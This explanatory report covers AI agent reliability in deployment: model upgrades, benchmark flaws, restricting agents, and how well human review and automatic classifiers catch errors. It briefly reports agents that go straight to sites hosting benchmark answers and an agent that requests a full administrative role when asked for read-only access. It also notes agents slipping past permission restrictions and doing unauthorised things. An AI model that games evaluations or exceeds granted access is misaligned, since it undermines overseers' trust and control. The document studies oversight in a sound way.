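Teams in the MAP study reported that their agents sometimes stopped working properly after a switch to a newer model. Most of the interviewed teams steer a model with written instructions, which they refine by correcting the current model's mistakes. A new model makes different mistakes, and the Princeton results show several differences between models that could disrupt a working system.

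Models differ in how accurately they state their confidence. Most models in the study were overconfident on τ-bench, but on GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 consistently understated its chances of success. If a clinic had a nurse take every request below 90% confidence, a threshold chosen for an overconfident model, then a model like Opus 4.7 would send her many requests that it had handled correctly. Gemini models and many Claude models also took far more actions on hard tasks, so a step limit that suited the old model could stop the new one before it finishes. Models also vary in how sensitive they are to wording, so an instruction that worked for one may not work for the next.

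An upgrade can do harm even when the new model is better on average. Suppose the clinic uses agent B, which always fails on the same 20 of every 100 requests, so staff handle those 20 themselves. A new model succeeds on 90 requests, including 15 of those 20, but fails on five that B always got right. Staff no longer check those five, so the number of errors that reach the insurer rises from zero to five.

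The clinic could find them by running both models several times on the same requests and comparing the results for each request, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* does with two versions of an agent. Three quarters of the teams interviewed for the MAP study had no benchmark for such a comparison.

The software around a model can also limit its performance. According to Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard for agents, Claude Opus 4.5 scored far higher on CORE-Bench when the researchers ran it in Anthropic's Claude Code instead of their own software and corrected some grading errors. A company that puts a new model into an old system may see only part of the improvement.

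### Why test scores differ from reliability at work

Faulty tests make agents look worse than they are. Earlier researchers found errors, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous requests, in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 53% of attempts on the original set and 72% on the cleaned one. Its predictability score also rose from 0.56 to 0.78, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. The remaining tasks may also be easier, so the errors may not explain the whole difference.

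Leaked answers can make agents look better than they are. The Princeton team found that its agents could open a file containing GAIA's answers, and that many went directly to websites that host them. The team blocked access to both for the final version. Clear instructions also make agents look better than they would in everyday work. Benchmark tasks need one correct result, so their instructions must be specific, while real requests may omit necessary details, such as which knee a doctor wants scanned.

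Most benchmarks also weight every failure equally and count a harmful success as a success. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check. The agent would pass an ordinary test because the caller happened to be the right person, but a fraudster could have got through in the same way. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, notes that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so a small test can easily miss the catastrophic ones. It also warns that agent rankings change with the choice of tasks, their difficulty and the judge.

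### Do the surveys of 2025 still describe today's agents?

Later models fail much less often on the same tests, so the failure rates behind the surveys are out of date. The developers' reasons for caution largely remain valid, because agents still vary from run to run and are poor at recognising their own mistakes. The consistency scores give little reason to expect that those teams could have removed their checks just by changing models.

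This is less certain for the newest models. The newest models in the Princeton study are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and *DMAIC-Bench* tested GPT-6 Astra with only three attempts on one kind of work. None of these studies tracks a deployed agent's performance on its own tasks through an upgrade, which is the measurement a clinic would most want.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that if reliability kept rising linearly, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be as hard as the one before. In their view, unsupervised work with high stakes needs success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%, far beyond what current tests can measure. Success on all 130 of an agent's τ-bench runs would establish only that its success rate was at least about 98%. To show 99.9% with 95% confidence, a team needs about 3,000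 independent runs without a single failure (own arithmetic). A clinic that sends 50 requests a week would take more than a year to collect that many runs, and would have to start again with the next model.

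## How do teams shorten and restrict what an agent does?

A new model alone seldom makes an agent dependable, so teams also design the system around it to prevent or contain errors. Some measures fix or reduce the steps an agent follows. Others let the agent choose its steps but limit what it can access, so that a mistake does less damage. Teams often combine several of these measures, all of which have drawbacks.

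| Measure | Failure it addresses | What the team gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the sequence of tasks | Skipped tasks, bad plans, errors that nobody can locate | Cases that need another order or an extra task |
| Limiting steps or model calls | Endless loops, long waits, runaway costs | Hard cases that the agent would have finished |
| Read-only access | Damage to live records and systems | Fixes by the agent, including trial fixes that would test a diagnosis |
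| Working in an isolated copy until tests pass | Faulty changes to live systems | Time to build the copy and the tests |
| Exposing a narrow set of operations | Malformed or destructive commands | Any action that developers did not provide |
| Matching the user's permissions | Showing or changing what the user may not see or change | Tasks that need wider access than the user has |
| Firm rules in ordinary code | Instructions that the model misreads or ignores | Judgment in exceptional cases |
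| Releasing to employees before customers | Harm to customers from early mistakes | Time, and early evidence of how customers behave |

### A fixed sequence: the insurance workflow

The insurance workflow in the MAP study starts with coverage lookup, followed by medical-necessity review and then risk identification. Pan and colleagues do not trace a single request through this workflow, so the example request below is invented.

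When a clinic wants approval for a knee scan, the agent looks up the patient's coverage in the insurer's records and returns a policy number and the insurer's criteria for scans. Ordinary code can then check that the policy belongs to this patient and covers the date of the scan. Anthropic calls such a check between tasks a gate. Without a gate, if the policy had expired, the agent would continue to the necessity review and compare the doctor's notes with the wrong criteria.

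In the second task, the agent looks for evidence that the patient meets each criterion, such as six weeks of physiotherapy. A second gate can confirm that the agent has cited a document for every criterion, but it cannot confirm that the document supports the claim. In the third task, the agent looks for reasons the insurer might refuse, such as a recent scan of the same knee. The request then goes to a nurse.

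Dividing the work this way makes each model call easier, because the model has one question to answer and needs only the instructions for it. Anthropic says this is the main purpose of the design and that its drawback is a longer wait.

The fixed order causes trouble when a later task reveals something that should have changed an earlier one. Suppose the doctor's notes mention that the patient hurt her knee at work, so her employer's insurer has to pay. An open-ended agent could go back and look up that insurer, but the workflow can't unless its developers built in a way to do so. Without one, it can at best stop and hand the case to the nurse. If it also has no test for workplace injuries, it may write a request that is well argued but addressed to the wrong insurer.

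### Limits on steps and model calls

A cap on steps protects mainly against loops. An agent that searches for a patient under a misspelled name may find nothing and keep rephrasing the search until something stops it. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which draws on usage data from customers of the company's monitoring software, recommends ending a run after a set number of calls or tokens (the units of text that models process). Otherwise a runaway loop can exhaust the organisation's quota with its model provider and interrupt other services.

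The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed usually chose their caps by rule of thumb. A cap stops agents that are making slow progress on a hard case as well as agents that are stuck, so it ends some runs that would have succeeded. If the agent must answer with whatever it has found when it reaches the cap, it can give a wrong answer because its search is unfinished. It is safer to pass the case to a person along with the records found so far.

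One team shortened its runs by skipping most of the reasoning. It built a database of common requests and the tool calls each one needs. For each new request, the software finds the stored request closest in meaning and carries out its calls. The team says this cut response times by orders of magnitude. But requests that are close in meaning can need different actions, such as "cancel my appointment" and "cancel my second appointment". The method therefore suits repetitive work in which mistakes do little harm.

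Datadog's data is too ambiguous to support or contradict the MAP survey on how many steps agents take. In Datadog's sample, 59% of requests to agent applications made only one service call, and 18% made three or more. Datadog uses these figures to argue that most agents still run as one program instead of several, and an agent can take 30 steps inside one program. But Datadog's short note on method could also mean that it counted model calls, which would be closer to steps.

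### Agents that cannot change live systems

Six of the 20 teams in the MAP interviews gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents helps site reliability engineers, who keep a company's online services running. It investigates a failure, writes a bug report and proposes a plan, and an engineer decides whether to carry it out. If the agent identifies the wrong server as the cause, the engineer may lose an hour, but the agent cannot make the failure worse.

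Read-only access also limits the evidence an agent can gather. An engineer who suspects a faulty update can undo it and see whether the service recovers, but a read-only agent can't, so its diagnosis stays a hypothesis until someone else tests it. Read-only access doesn't protect confidential data either. Of the 29 MAP respondents who described their agent's data, 20 said that it retrieves confidential or sensitive information. An agent that can read a patient's record can copy it into a report that the wrong person opens.

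Three teams let their agents make changes, but only in an isolated or simulated environment. One of these agents is the freely exploring one that updates Spark programs. In its copy of the live system, it can change a program, run it, read the error and try something else until the tests pass. The developers don't have to predict its steps, because a failed attempt only uses computing time.

The insurance agent could not work this way. A clinic can copy its own records but not the insurer's decision, so no test inside the copy can show whether the insurer will approve a request. For the incident agent, engineers could build a copy of the service, but a failure that occurs only under the load of a million users may never appear there. An agent therefore needs a good test as well as an isolated copy to explore freely. Even in programming, tests miss problems that nobody thought to check for,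 and Anthropic considers human review crucial for judging whether working code fits the wider system.

### Narrow operations, permissions and rules in code

A team can also give an agent access to only part of a live system. The developers of the incident agent built wrapper APIs around their production tools. An API is a set of commands through which one program uses another, and a wrapper passes on only some of them, often in simpler form. A clinic's agent, for example, could have a single command, "save draft request", instead of the right to write anything to the database. It then couldn't delete a record, even if the model generated a delete command, but it also couldn't correct a misspelled name unless somebody added a command for that.

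Narrowing an agent's operations can prevent errors as well as limit their damage. Anthropic built a coding agent that, after moving to a different folder, made mistakes with relative file paths, which give a file's location starting from the current folder. The developers changed the tool to accept only complete paths, and they report that the model then used it flawlessly. They had spent more time improving the agent's tools than its main instructions.

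Another team in the MAP study gives its agent the same permissions as the employee it works for. If a salesperson can't open the payroll files, neither can the agent when it answers her questions. The team said this is still hard to enforce, because an agent can get around the restrictions when tools and documents have conflicting permissions. For example, a search tool with wider access than the salesperson might return a payroll file.

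A user's permissions may also be far broader than the task requires. A nurse may be allowed to open every patient's record, while an agent preparing a single request needs only one record. TechRadar's *Trustworthy AI starts with surviving production failures*, an opinion article by the technology chief of the software company Diagrid, describes access to a whole database as the common mistake and recommends limiting each agent to the data its task needs. The same limit then applies to an attacker who takes over the agent.

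A team can put a rule about an agent's behaviour in the model's instructions or in ordinary code. If the instructions forbid refunds above $500, the model will usually comply, but an insistent customer may still persuade it to issue a larger one. If the payment software rejects refunds above $500, the agent can't issue one whatever the model produces. But code can enforce only rules that a program can evaluate. It can check whether a policy was active on a given day, but not whether a covering letter describes the patient's pain fairly. A fixed limit will also block a $520 refund that any manager would have approved.

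Many teams seem to rely heavily on instructions. Datadog estimates that 69% of the text its customers send to models is system prompts, which contain standing instructions, policies and guidance on using tools. Four of 33 respondents in the MAP survey had system prompts longer than 10,000 tokens. Interviewees said such prompts often grow as developers add an instruction for each new exception. Some of these instructions, such as a fixed spending limit, would be more dependable as code.

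### Saved progress in long processes

Long processes also fail for reasons unrelated to the model's judgment. A connection drops, a server restarts, or the model provider refuses a call because the customer has reached its usage limit. In Datadog's data, 5% of model calls returned an error in February 2026, and usage limits caused 60% of those errors. In March, 2% of calls returned an error, and usage limits caused almost a third of them. At a 2% error rate, about 64% of processes with 50 calls would hit at least one error if errors were independent (own arithmetic). Software can often retry a single failed call, but this works less well against usage limits because every retry adds to the load.

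The TechRadar article describes a sales agent that fails at step nine of ten. A simple system starts again from step one, which means paying again for the eight steps that had already worked. With a technique called durable execution, the software saves the result of each step as it finishes. After the failure, it restores the first eight results and continues with step nine. Diagrid sells software for this, but the technique was already standard in other systems that spread work over many computers.

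Saving progress helps much more in longer processes. Suppose interruptions stop 2% of steps. If every interruption sends the agent back to the start, a ten-step process takes 11.2 steps on average and a 100-step process takes 327. With saved progress, they take 10.2 and 102 (own arithmetic).

Saved progress does not protect against wrong results. Engineers often call the saved records "checkpoints", but the software saves whatever a step returned, without anyone inspecting it. If a clinic's agent picks an expired policy at step three and crashes at step nine, it will resume with that policy. If the insurer's system rejected the form at step nine because the policy had expired, resuming there will lead to the same rejection every time. Unlike a crash, choosing the wrong policy produces no error that software can detect. Once a person or a test has traced the problem to step three, the team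 can keep the saved results of the first two steps and redo the rest.

Resuming can also cause errors. If the agent sent the form but crashed before the software recorded this, the agent will send the form again. Developers can prevent duplicates by attaching a unique number to each form, provided the insurer's system ignores any submission with a number it has already received.

### Restricted agents in practice

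The advice to prefer simple workflows goes back at least to December 2024, when Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic published *Building effective agents*. They had worked with dozens of teams and found that the most successful used simple patterns instead of complex frameworks. They advised developers to start with the simplest solution, often a single model call with a document search, and to add steps only if they demonstrably improved the results. The post gives no success rates for the different designs, so the advice is based more on experience than on measurement. The current version, whose examples name models from 2025, keeps the recommendation. Anthropic's later guide, *Building Effective AI Agents*, puts more emphasis on the strengths of agents that direct their own work, such as recovering from errors.

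Restricted designs were still common in late 2026. In *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, Lorica (2026) looked at banks, utilities, manufacturers and other organisations outside the technology industry. Their agents generally worked within clear boundaries, especially where mistakes had consequences. Lorica warns that most of the published results come from the companies or their suppliers, and that warning applies to all the deployments below.

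Duke Energy, an American electricity company, uses agents in interconnection studies, which examine how a new power plant would affect the grid. According to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*, the agents prepare data and run the studies, but established simulation software does the calculations. The model therefore can't get the physics wrong, although it could still give the simulator the wrong data. John Pressley, a managing director at Duke, says engineers lead the work and "make all final engineering decisions". Amazon Web Services, which supplies the agents, says they cut data preparation from about two weeks to hours. Data preparation is only one part of the interconnection process, in which American projects that began operating in 2025 had spent a median of more than five years.

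DBS, a bank in Singapore, uses agents to draft credit memos, the documents it uses to decide on large corporate loans. Computer Weekly describes a chain of 70 to 80 agents that gather material from annual reports, news and the bank's own notes and put it into a standard format. The bank's data chief, Nimish Panchmatia, said the output is not ready for approval, and relationship managers question the system about it first. Chief executive Tan Su Shan told The Business Times that a credit manager makes the final decision.

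The large number of agents does not imply much autonomy. finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers*, citing a statement from the bank, refers to agents that perform more than 70 tasks, so each "agent" may handle little more than one task in a long workflow. A long workflow is risky even when each task is narrow. If a memo required 75 tasks and each had a 1% chance of introducing a serious error, only 47% of memos would be free of serious errors (own arithmetic). An error in one part of a memo may not affect the rest, but someone still has to find it.

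DBS tested the system with 150 employees before extending it to about 1,500. The tools it offers customers do much less. *The trust* (Chaban, 2026), an interview with Panchmatia published by the bank's supplier Google Cloud, describes a chatbot that answers corporate customers without human review. It handles questions about forms and fees, but no transactions or advice. For retail customers, DBS plans to let its assistant carry out selected actions, such as blocking or replacing a card. According to CFOtech Asia, the assistant will work only after the customer logs in and only on that customer's instructions. This limits it to a few operations and to the user's own permissions.

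Berenberg, a German bank, has also started with its own staff. Google Cloud reports that employees can choose from centrally managed agents, and that the bank has no interest in fully automated decisions. An agent that does well with employees may still do worse with customers, because employees know the bank's vocabulary, notice implausible answers, and have little reason to trick the agent into a refund. Internal use can also do serious harm, since a bank can lose far more from a bad loan than from a wrong answer about a form.

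### Will these restrictions become obsolete?

Critics of fixed workflows object that they fail on unusual cases and that teams have to rebuild them as models improve. Nick Ung of the ride-hailing company Lyft raised the first objection in a conversation with Lorica, saying that overly scripted workflows can keep agents from handling situations developers did not anticipate. Lyft sends sensitive issues such as fraud and safety to people, but does not prescribe every step its agents take. Lorica concludes that teams should limit an agent's authority without unnecessarily restricting how it reasons.

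Lyft still controls its agents closely in other ways. Support specialists write the instructions for simple customer issues, and engineers review them before the agent goes live. The engineers also supply the tools and automatic checks, including one for references to nonexistent tools. Technical teams remain responsible for the more complex agents. Lyft's example therefore counts against scripting every step, but not against the other measures.

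People can handle the unusual cases, but only if something identifies them. If the insurance workflow suits 90 requests out of 100, something has to send the other ten to the nurse. A question about workplace injuries at the start would identify the knee patient's case, but developers are likely to add it only after such a case has gone wrong. Each addition also makes the workflow longer and harder to maintain.

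Panchmatia gives an example of the second objection in his interview with Chaban. DBS wanted accurate investment advisory sheets, so it built its own system to make a language model reason in stages. Nine months later, ordinary models could do this without help, which made the bank's system redundant. Panchmatia says the bank still learned a lot from the work. DBS now designs its systems so that it can change models easily.

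A team that replaces its model still has to adapt the system around it. One team in the MAP study had to keep old models running alongside new ones because its workflows depended on how the old ones behaved. Datadog found that GPT-4o, from 2024, was still the most common model in its customers' data in March 2026. This suggests that many companies put off adapting their systems to newer models, though price or habit may explain some of it.

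Some restrictions will become obsolete sooner than others. DBS's reasoning system made up for a weakness of the models, so better models made it unnecessary. But the bank would want customers to log in before they can block a card even if its agent never made a mistake. A fixed sequence of tasks makes up for poor planning, which will matter less as models improve, but it also lets a team test intermediate results and find which task went wrong. The team that updates Spark programs can do without those intermediate tests because it has a fast test of the finished result, while a clinic that may wait weeks for the insurer's answer has more reason to keep them.

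## How is agents' work reviewed, and how many errors does review catch?

A request with the wrong policy number can pass every automatic check in a workflow, and then only a person who looks at the work can stop it. Companies rely heavily on human review. In Dynatrace's survey of senior leaders, people verified more than two thirds of agents' decisions, according to Help Net Security's *Agentic AI edges closer to everyday production use*. The figure is based on leaders' reports about their own companies, and it doesn't distinguish a nurse who reopens the patient's record from one who clicks "approve" without reading.

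### Forms of review

| Form | Example at the clinic | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | A nurse approves every lookup and submission | A single harmful or forbidden action, before it happens | Actions that the agent left out, and harm from several actions that each look reasonable |
| Approval of the finished output | A nurse reads the draft before it goes to the insurer | Wrong or missing content that is visible in the draft | Errors in sources she does not reopen, and damage done along the way |
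| Sampling after the fact | A supervisor rereads 5% of the requests already sent | Errors that recur | Most one-off errors |
| Routing by a model judge | A model scores every draft, and a nurse reads the doubtful ones and a random share of the rest | Errors that the judge finds doubtful | Most errors that the judge finds convincing |

Approval before each action works best when one action is plainly wrong. In an example from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automatic check stopped it, but a person comparing the request with the action could also have seen the mismatch. Omissions are much harder to catch this way. If a patient has two insurers and the agent looks up only one, a nurse approving each lookup sees only reasonable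 requests and gets no prompt for the missing one.

A nurse who reads the finished draft may notice that it mentions only one insurer, but she probably won't notice that a policy expired last month unless she opens the insurer's record herself, which repeats part of the agent's work. Approving the finished output also can't prevent actions the agent has already taken, so this kind of review suits agents that only make recommendations, such as the read-only incident agent in the MAP study.

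Checking a sample of an agent's work after it has taken effect can reveal repeated errors, but it is too late to prevent the ones it finds. A supervisor who rereads a random 5% of requests has a 5% chance of seeing any single faulty one. If the agent makes the same mistake in 60 requests, the chance that at least one is in the sample is 95% (own arithmetic). Once the supervisor finds one, the clinic can correct the cause and look for the others.

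Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed use a model judge to decide which responses people review. One team automates insurance work and the other assists cloud engineers. The judge gives each response a confidence score, and experts check the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Every interviewed team that used a model judge combined it with human review.

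The random share is mainly a test of the judge. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests contain an error, and the judge sends the nurse 200 requests that include 70 of the faulty ones. The other 800 contain 30 errors. If she reads a random 80 of those, she can expect to find three errors and miss 27. From those three, she can estimate that roughly 4% of the requests the judge did not send her contain an error, with a plausible range of 1% to 10%. If the judge were no better than chance, she would expect to find eight errors in the same sample, which would suggest that the team should stop relying on it (own arithmetic).

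Rabanser and colleagues found that agents are poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. A judge running on a similar model may therefore accept the same mistakes, but it can do better if it has information the agent lacked, such as the insurer's current list of policies.

### How carefully do people review?

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Frequent requests can cause approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. The Resilient Cyber newsletter article *the human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of these requests. By August 2026, they approved 97%.

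The approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99.9% of commands. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which is more informative. They evidently read plans, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and they may reject one because they changed their minds, not because the agent made an error. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts turned off.

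To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

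Testers refused only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. An automatic classifier, a model that decides whether each action may go ahead, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the drop, but testers who click quickly also get through more prompts, so those who saw a dangerous command late may have been less careful from the start.

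The experiment probably understates how well people protect their own work. The testers had no project of their own at risk, and a dangerous command in a test environment may not have seemed worth stopping. Anthropic also sells the product whose automatic classifier performed best in the comparison. The company did not report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, the artificial setting alone does not easily explain the low catch rate for *clearly* dangerous commands.

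The pattern was similar in real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. A model graded the harm. Users chose which approval method to use, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

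In the same experiment, the testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's. Together, the two caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands, hardly more than the classifier alone (own arithmetic). Commands that one check misses seem to be harder for the other to catch as well, so a team cannot multiply two reviewers' miss rates to estimate how many errors both will miss. A person who saw only the few commands that a classifier flagged as uncertain might be more attentive than these testers, but the experiment did not test this.

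Experienced developers appear to review code much more carefully than people review permission prompts. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 more. All had at least three years of professional experience. Nine of the 13 used an agent to write code within their own expertise, and all nine carefully reviewed every change it made. They compared the old and new code, ran tests or tried the program by hand.

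Participants also kept each assignment small, giving their agents a median of 1.8 instructions per prompt. Two developers had plans with more than 70 items but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. Survey respondents said they modified the agent's code about half the time on average, and none considered agents suitable for completely autonomous work.

Three participants reviewed differently when working on unfamiliar tasks. They watched the agent's decisions and checked whether the program behaved properly, but did not necessarily read the code. That can catch a button that does nothing, but not a security flaw that stays hidden in normal use. A clinic would have the same problem if it replaced the nurse with a receptionist, who could check that a form is complete but not whether the doctor's notes justify the scan.

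Huang and colleagues did not measure how many errors the developers caught. Participants knew that researchers were watching and recording them, which may have made them more thorough than usual. The study is good evidence that skilled people can and sometimes do read everything an agent produces, but it cannot show whether they would still do so when they are busy and have 20 changes waiting.

### What happens when reviewers miss errors

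The earlier checkpoint calculation assumed that reviewers catch every error. With an error rate of 2% per step and a review every 13 steps, 23% of segments contain an error. If reviewers catch 70% of those, a rate assumed for illustration, they still accept about 7 bad segments for every 77 good ones, so about 8% of accepted segments contain an error. The table shows how the result changes with the catch rate, for single segments and for a 39-step task made up of three segments.

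| Bad segments that reviewers catch | Accepted segments that contain an error | 39-step tasks without an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 45% |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment | 21% | 50% |
| 70% | 8% | 77% |
| 95% | 1.5% | 96% |

A reviewer as inattentive as the paid testers would therefore add little protection. The calculation assumes that reviewers never reject good work and that nobody finds an error later, when the agent builds on it.

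If the catch rate stays the same, reviewing more often only slightly raises the chance of an error-free result. With a 70% catch rate, the 39-step task finishes without an error 74% of the time with a single review at the end, 77% with three reviews, and 79% with a review after every step. Shorter segments contain fewer errors each, but there are more segments in which to miss one. Frequent reviews help mostly by reducing the work that has to be repeated.

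Frequent review can let more errors through if it makes reviewers careless. Suppose the nurse catches 70% of bad drafts when she reads one finished request, but only 13.6% of errors when she must approve each of the 39 steps. The share of requests without an error would fall from 74% to 51% (own arithmetic). The earlier case for short segments therefore holds only if reviewers stay attentive.

### What review costs

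Careful review limits how much time an agent can save. If a nurse needs 30 minutes to prepare a request herself and 10 minutes to check the agent's draft properly, the agent can at most triple the number of requests she handles, however fast it works. If she skims each draft in two minutes, she can handle 15 times as many as she could alone, so a clinic that measures only the number of requests will reward her for skimming.

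*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that colleagues can inspect before somebody merges it into the main program. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, and include logs of when developers used AI tools.

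By April 2026, each active developer at the company was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
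| Pull requests that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automatic AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company handled before, it now handled about 310. Roughly 65 of those had a human comment, up from 39, so visible human review grew overall. But the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99 (own arithmetic). The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. Such approvals are not necessarily careless, since a good change may need no comment, but better code probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

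Review also took longer. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Before the rise in volume, the slowest tenth of pull requests with human comments took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall delays fell again mainly because more changes bypassed this queue.

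Automatic review may help with the volume of pull requests, but it has not yet solved the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which combined a survey of developers with interviews, found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of handling more pull requests. This finding is a correlation, and the interviews suggest that it is teams with too many pull requests that turn to AI review. In the survey, 79% of respondents used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, and 89% checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid, so automatic review also creates some work for reviewers.

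### Does review hold output back?

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of merged changes doubled even though review delayed them, because the company let more changes through with less human attention. The study cannot show how much output would have grown if every change had still needed a human review with comments.

Quality did not visibly suffer either. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The lost reviews may have been catching few serious errors, the automatic reviewers may have caught such errors instead, or the company may have exempted mainly safe changes. There may also be damage that these measures miss, such as code that works today but is hard to maintain. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. They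 also regard the company as an unusually favourable case, with unlimited spending on AI tools and many new projects.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) find a much larger gap between gains in coding and gains in finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier. Adopting every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%. The number of projects a developer worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases (packaged versions that users can install) by 30%.

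The researchers attribute this to human bottlenecks such as reviewing code and launching apps. In their model, each stage of production combines the output of the stage before it with human effort, and they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. A low elasticity means that more of one input cannot make up for a shortage of the other. If X is the code coming in, H is human effort, and both have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives a stage the output

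(½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3).

With X and H both starting at 1, raising X to 2.8 increases output by 24%, and unlimited code would increase it by only 26%. The equal weights are our simplification, but the calculation shows why even a very large increase in code could produce few additional releases.

Demirer and colleagues obtained this estimate by fitting the model to the same shrinking gains it is supposed to explain, so the estimate does not independently confirm that people are the bottleneck. Even if the model is right, the human effort after coding also includes deciding what to build, combining changes and preparing a launch, so the 30% does not show how much of the delay is due to review.

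Other explanations are possible. A team that publishes a new version every month will still publish 12 a year, even if each contains three times as many changes. Agents may also write more code than a job needs, or code for experiments that nobody intended to release. Lines of code rose far more than commits did, which fits that explanation. Most of the four large app marketplaces in the study had more new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. Faster review would not change that if people don't want the new apps, though good apps may need longer to find users.

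Review therefore probably limits output, and He and colleagues observed the review queue directly. Neither study shows that review is the main limit. Both also concern software, where automatic tests can do more of the checking than in work such as insurance approval.

### Are companies giving up human approval?

In August 2026, the technology publication VentureBeat surveyed companies about letting agents change live systems based on automatic tests, without a person's approval. The 140 responses, reported in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026), suggest that companies are becoming more cautious.

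| Among organisations that deploy autonomous agents | July 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Already allow some unreviewed changes, or are building towards it within a year | 75% | 56% |
| Expect to keep human approval for the foreseeable future | 20% | 42% |

The 56% includes 32% who already allowed unreviewed changes in August, for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% who were working towards it. About 118 of the 140 respondents deployed autonomous agents, so even a random sample of that size would give the 56% a margin of error of about nine percentage points (own arithmetic).

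Respondents were self-selected VentureBeat readers and panel members, with a different group each month. Final decision-makers on AI purchases made up 44% of the July group and 53% of the August group. Among them, the share allowing or building towards unreviewed changes fell from 88% to 61%, so the different mix of jobs does not explain the decline. The companies may still have differed in other ways. Reported use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% over the same month, which is implausibly fast for real adoption and suggests that the two groups were not comparable.

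In August, 30% of respondents named human review as the reliability investment that would grow most over the next year, compared with 31% in July. If many companies had decided within that month to keep human reviewers, one might expect more of them to plan to spend money on review. The August answers are reasonable evidence that companies are divided over unreviewed changes, but the comparison with July is weak evidence that opinion has shifted.

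The survey also gives a reason for caution about relying on tests alone. Of respondents whose organisations test before release, 61% reported at least one agent or model feature in the past year that passed internal tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. This figure doesn't measure how good the tests are, because it counts organisations rather than releases. If 2% of features failed after passing tests, a company that released 50 would have a 64% chance of at least one such failure. A company that released five would need a failure rate of about 17% for a similar chance (own arithmetic). The figure also doesn't show that a person would have done better than the tests, because people may have approved some of the features that failed.

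## Where do agents already work for long stretches, and what has gone wrong?

Some agents already work for more than an hour between human inputs, and in one project about 64 agents worked for 11 days under a single engineer. Nearly all the documented cases are in software development or in AI companies' own research, where checking is unusually quick and somebody is usually watching. These cases show that agents can work for longer than the short runs in the MAP study. In some cases, agents also did things that nobody had authorised, which better accuracy alone would not have prevented.

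### How long do coding agents run?

In a February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic measured how long turns last in Claude Code. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median turn was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, while nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same.

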